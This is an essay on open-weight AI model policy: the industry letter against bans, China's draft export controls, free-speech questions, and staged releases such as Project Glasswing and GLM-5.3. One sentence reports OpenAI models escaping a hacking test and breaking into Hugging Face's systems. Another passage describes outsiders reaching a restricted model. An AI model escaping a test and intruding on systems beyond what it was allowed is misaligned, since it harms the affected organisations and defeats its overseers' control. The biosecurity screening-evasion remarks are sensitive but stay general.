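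On July 24, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The letter was part of an industry campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. The version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists many more signatories.

The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They argue against a ban because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need equally good models. They add that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its flaws, whereas a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They also want lawmakers to treat ordinary distillation as a normal technique and deal separately with unlawful copying.

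Many of the signatories have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Hugging Face and Featherless also signed, so the companies that would have to enforce a ban are among its opponents. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined the expanded list. Only days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A company can see a danger in open weights and still oppose a ban, so the two positions are compatible.

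Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He wants the government to restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

He disagrees with the letter about defence. In biology, he argues, a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years, so giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. This argument seems right for biology but less clearly right for software, where a defender can sometimes install a fix within hours. Amodei would use tests before release to settle such questions.

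Critics also suspect Anthropic's motives. According to Axios, the White House adviser David Sacks and others say closer scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei replies that less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, should be exempt. That exemption would help small developers, but not a company that publishes its own models to compete with Anthropic's best.

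Mandatory testing still raises the question of bans because, as MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a review can't be enforced unless the government can ban a model that fails. He opposes banning open models as a category but would outlaw the dangerous ones. By August, however, the US government's voluntary review programme apparently excluded open-weight models.

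Testers should remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, since criminals will use that version. Some people think testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that users can sometimes remove safeguards from closed models too, but testing the model without its safeguards answers the objection better.

### China's draft controls

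China moved towards restricting exports of some of its AI models while Americans debated whether to keep Chinese models out. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. On October 16, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

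China's draft is almost the reverse of US practice. It would let foreigners use a hosted model but might stop them from getting a copy. In June the US Commerce Department treated access to a hosted model as an export, while its rule on weights exempted published weights. China's approach makes more sense if a government wants to be able to reverse its decision later.

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models, with consequences for countries that want AI they control. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke was less alarmed, arguing in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply but was not doing so. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared, which supports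 her reading.

Foreign users would lose future models under such controls but keep the ones they had already downloaded.

### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a law against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

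The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to fit into that reasoning because nobody wrote them or can read them as an argument. But the Supreme Court has treated the publication of plain data as speech, and researchers learn from studying weights.

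Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them because of what they do when a computer runs them. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that code was speech but found that the order targeted its function. By then people had copied DeCSS across the internet, and it remained easy to find afterwards. The case suggests that a US court might uphold an order against a website hosting dangerous weights, but that the order wouldn't remove copies held elsewhere.

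Courts are most suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In 1965, the US Supreme Court said that a film censor had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and get prompt court approval for any lasting ban. A similar procedure for weights would protect developers from an official who delayed a release indefinitely or blocked it for political reasons. But a quick decision would be difficult, because testing a new model for unfamiliar dangers can take months.

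### Whether a ban would stop only the law-abiding

The most common practical objection to a ban is that it would stop honest companies while criminals downloaded the model from abroad. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that many countries restrict guns and are safer as a result. He argues that criminals would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud service, and that US law can regulate both.

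He overstates how much criminals need those companies, since LLaMA spread by torrent and many useful models run on a home computer. But his broader point about friction is sound. Most people give up when something becomes inconvenient, unreliable and illegal, so a ban can do good without stopping everyone.

How much a ban helps depends on who causes the harm. Suppose that 1,000 casual misusers each do one unit of harm and 10 determined ones each do 100, for a total of 2,000. If a ban stops 80% of the casual misusers and 10% of the determined ones, the total falls to 1,100, a reduction of 45%. Fake sexual images may be roughly like this. If each determined misuser could instead do 10,000 units of harm, as with a biological weapon, the same ban would prevent more harm, 10,800 units rather than 900, but the total would fall by only 11%, from 101,000 to 90,200.

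The calculation leaves out what honest users lose. If Washington banned a Chinese model, American hospitals and startups would have to give it up while their foreign competitors kept using it. That might be acceptable for a model with a rare and very dangerous ability, but it is a large loss to accept for a slight reduction in fraud that criminals could commit with a dozen other models.

MacCarthy thinks the main obstacle is foreign data centres and companies that US law can't easily reach, so he proposes an agreement with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He would make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give American negotiators something to offer. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation is possible, because China has its own reasons to fear an engineered pandemic. If both governments ordered their countries' download sites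 and cloud providers to remove the same model, it would be available in far fewer places.

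## Project Glasswing and GLM-5.3: giving defenders time before wide release

A government that wants to recall a dangerous model has to find the copies. It can instead help protect whatever people might attack with the model. Once a bank fixes a flaw in its software, no model can exploit that flaw, including copies on private disks that nobody will ever find.

Defenders need time to make fixes before an attack, and a developer can give them some by letting them use a new model before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and the Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) did it in August with GLM-5.3.

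### Who took part in Project Glasswing

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to look for flaws in their own products and in software that many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Amazon's cloud business, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

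The model had already found flaws that people had missed for decades. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers had patched both by the time of the announcement.

In early June Anthropic widened access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Organisations had lobbied for access for the previous two months. Choosing partners whose software is widely used makes sense, because one fix in a browser protects everyone who installs it. But those fixes don't protect a hospital's custom software, and the hospital will face the same attackers without a head start.

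### Flaws found, patched and installed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's first update, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. By October the total across all severities was at least 129,000 verified flaws, found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because its figures come from a survey of only some partners.

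The evidence on fixes is less complete. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

The clearest figures concern open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) tracks these flaws on a public dashboard. On November 2 it showed:

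| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |
| Patches installed by users | No count |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The true share may be a little higher, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many of the reports were recent.

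Finding flaws now takes less time than confirming and fixing them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. In May a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code move faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for checking a company's own software, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

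Anthropic has tried to help with the slower steps. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches deployed. In August it set up a $35 million fund to help open-source developers make fixes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund pays in credits for using Claude, which can draft patches, but volunteers still have to find time to check them. The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

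A patch protects only the machines that install it. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla's fixes probably reached most users quickly. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers fixed wolfSSL, but each device's manufacturer must include the new version in its own update, and some devices will never get one.

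Patching is in effect a recall of faulty software, and as with other recalls, reaching every owner is hard. It is still much more likely to succeed than recalling a dangerous model, because people with vulnerable devices want them fixed, while a criminal who has the model wants to keep it.

### Was Glasswing a failure?

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks the results look like "a staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reports this number. The count probably leaves out many of the 629, because it comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which reveals a flaw's details only after the period for private fixing ends.

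Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as flaws that Anthropic had listed twice itself. Garrity instead takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. His criticism of the quality of some reports is better supported. In October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the service, judged six to be minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

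Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic. He sees this as a reason to doubt that the flaws were very dangerous. But the number would also be low if the partners had succeeded in their goal of fixing flaws before attackers found them, and the count alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret is normal practice, since publishing the details would help attackers, but it means outsiders can't check most of the 129,000.

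Glasswing's harder problem is the limited time it gave defenders. On November 4, two days after the date of the dashboard's figures, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had done about as well as Mythos 5 on some of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Defenders had had a head start of about seven months, but as far as Anthropic knew, nearly nine in ten of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched.

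### The uninvited users

Restricted access to Mythos Preview failed on the day Anthropic announced the model. A handful of people in a private Discord group got into it that day, according to Bloomberg reporting described in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating.

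David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "it was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, which is a guess. But his basic point holds for any such programme, because each added partner protects more software but also gives more people a chance to pass the access on.

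Despite the article's title, the reports describe people using the model on someone else's servers and don't suggest that they obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore still close the accounts and look at what the group had done. It could have done neither if a partner had leaked a copy of the weights, so early access for defenders is much safer when the model stays hosted.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

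Z.AI normally gives its weights away, so it used a waiting period instead of a permanent restriction. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners first tried the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened it to more users through its hosted service, and finally published the full weights.

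GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from further training. *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, says its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, its score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, against 78% for the best closed model. Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find flaws but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, didn't intend such a large gain in exploiting them. Because a model's abilities can surprise its developer, the developer has good reason to test it before giving up control.

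Z.AI also reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

The two-week delay was better than publishing at once, but it was very short. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw from Anthropic's scans. If a partner found a flaw on the first day, the patch would typically have been ready on the day the weights came out, and most users would not yet have installed it. Z.AI also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still holding back the full one.

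Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release. The Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), an article on the news site Newsroom America, describes an October report in which Anthropic called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk, largely because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the two companies largely agree that people can modify the model outside Z.AI's control.

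### If a released model proves too dangerous

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework (Tse et al.), which sorts models into three zones. A developer can freely publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk stays acceptable even after someone strips out its safeguards. A yellow-zone model calls for a staged or restricted release, like that of GLM-5.3. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

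A model can also move into the red zone after its weights are public, for instance if researchers discover a new way to misuse it. The developer can't suspend a release that has already happened. Tse and colleagues write that mitigation must then "shift to ecosystem-level responses", meaning action by the other organisations that handle the model or could be harmed by it. Download sites and companies that run the model can check who their customers are and watch for abuse. Developers can share warnings, and study attempts to misuse similar hosted models for clues about what people are doing with private copies.

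The framework also considers society's defences when assigning a model to a zone. A model might be acceptable in a country that patches hospital software quickly and screens DNA orders, but not in one that does neither. This is sensible, but released weights become available in every country on the same day. A developer that judged the risk by the best-defended countries would expose the others to it without asking them.

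Tse and colleagues largely leave it to developers to weigh risks and benefits, and accept that developers will reach different conclusions. Z.AI is therefore helping to write rules that it would apply to itself. The framework would be stronger if someone without a model to release made the judgement.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). People can build on an untouched valley next year, but they can't easily restore one they have already built on. Arrow and Fisher showed that if waiting brings better information, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even to someone who cares only about the average outcome.

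Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it does 150 units of harm in the second period. Immediate release is worth, on average:

10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5

The developer could instead host the model for the first period. This brings a benefit of only 8, because some people can't use a hosted model, but the developer finds out whether the model is dangerous and publishes the weights only if it is safe:

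8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17

Waiting isn't always better. It costs 2 units in the first period and an average of 1 in the second, so it pays only if the expected harm is greater than 3:

| Harm if the model is dangerous | Release at once | Host first |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 17 |
| 30 | 17 | 17 |
| 20 | 18 | 17 |

Most models are too weak to do great harm, so the bottom row applies to them. A small translation model, for example, doesn't need a trial period.

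The example assumes that the developer always notices a dangerous model while hosting it. If the developer noticed only half of them, hosting first would be worth 10 in the top row, still twice as much as releasing immediately. Hosting first would remain the better choice as long as the developer noticed at least one dangerous model in seven.

The choice also depends on what other developers do. If a rival was certain to publish an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the expected harm of 15 would occur anyway, and hosting first would be worth 2, compared with 5 for immediate release. This matters when open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. The case for waiting then depends on how much defenders can reduce the harm in those months.

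### Where defence can keep pace

Software is the most hopeful case because a patch can remove a flaw completely, but attackers can still identify machines that haven't installed it.

Biological weapons require a different defence, which is to screen orders for DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from published instructions needs DNA, and most people would have to order it, as the researchers who rebuilt horsepox did. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works whichever model the customer consulted, and it depends on a limited number of companies instead of millions of device owners. But one careless supplier is enough to defeat it, and in many countries it is voluntary. A customer might also split an order between companies or buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA.

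The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders needs patches too. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that the software missed some of the new versions. The software's makers then updated it, and it caught far more of them. Because few companies run such software, an update can protect almost everyone within weeks.

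Fake intimate images don't depend on a flaw that defenders could patch. Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which limits their spread but comes after the victim has been humiliated. Giving defenders early access to an image model would achieve little, because victims couldn't use it to protect themselves. For this kind of harm, what the developer releases matters much more than when they release it.

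Voice cloning falls in between. A bank that identifies customers by voice can switch to another check before a better model comes out, if someone warns it in time. A grandmother who gets a call from what sounds like her grandson has to rely on having heard about the trick.

### Open weights in defenders' hands

Supporters of open weights argue that holding models back also weakens defence, because defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems and run it themselves, as Tse and colleagues note.

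In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems by OpenAI models that had escaped from a hacking test. It first tried using leading US models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model, Axios reported.

Vetting users can reduce this problem, and in October Anthropic began offering three levels of access to approved security teams. In a test of 50 hacking tasks described by The Hacker News, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams with the basic defensive level of access, and none for teams approved for simulated attacks. Vetted access can therefore work well for an organisation that already has the right approval, but one without it has no time to apply after discovering a break-in.

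Attackers also benefit from open models. They need only one unpatched flaw and don't have to wait for volunteers to review their work. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

These arguments are reasons to give defenders a strong open model, but not to publish it on the day it is finished. The software industry conventionally allows about 90 days to fix a newly discovered flaw before publishing the details. If Z.AI had held GLM-5.3's weights for 90 days while keeping the model available to maintainers, defenders would have received the same weights in mid-November, with more of the flaws the model could find already patched.
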